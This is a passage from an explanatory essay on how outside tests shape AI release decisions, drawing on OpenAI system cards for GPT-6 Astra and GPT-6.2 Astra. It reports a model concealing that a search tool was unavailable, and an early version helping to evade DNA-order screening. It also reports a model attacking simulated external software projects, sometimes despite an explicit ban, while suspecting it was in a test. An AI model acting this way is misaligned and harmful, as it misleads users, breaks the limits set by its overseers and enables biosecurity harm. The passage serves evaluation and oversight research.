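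In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tests honesty with its own coding and search tasks instead. One test gives the model a job that normally needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable, and checks whether the model admits this in its final answer. In the updated version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The test is closer to everyday work than MASK's role-play, and it seems to need no private user data, so a university could have made something similar.

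### Outside tests and release decisions

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important safety points about the GPT-6 Astra launch without naming any outside benchmark. The omission is weak evidence about how OpenAI made the decision, since a short summary has little room for test names. But together with the counterfactuals for biology and hacking, it suggests that university benchmarks mostly supported conclusions OpenAI could have reached without them.

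Outside testers had a clearer effect on the next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and reported its first findings four days later. One early version, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied an updated version on November 6, which refused every request. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

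This is good evidence that an outside test changed a model before release. The change may have made little difference to ordinary users, because every version with the full safeguards had refused the requests from the start. But it added a second layer of protection in case the filters failed. The test came from a non-profit with early access, which most university groups do not have.

An outside finding does not always lead to a visible change. In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoy. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a different test, which gave the model a difficult hacking exercise and what appeared to be accidental internet access. The model attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

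The model often suspected that the situation was a simulation, so the institute could not tell how it would behave in a real one. Even so, the test revealed a problem that OpenAI's honeypot had missed. OpenAI published the finding and released the model. The card does not link any particular safeguard to the finding.

The biology, hacking and self-improvement sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separate the evaluations OpenAI used to assess risk levels from "additional informational assessments", which makes each test's role easier to see. If other companies did the same and named each test's maker, outsiders could count how often academic tests support a risk rating. They still wouldn't know what the company would have decided without each test.
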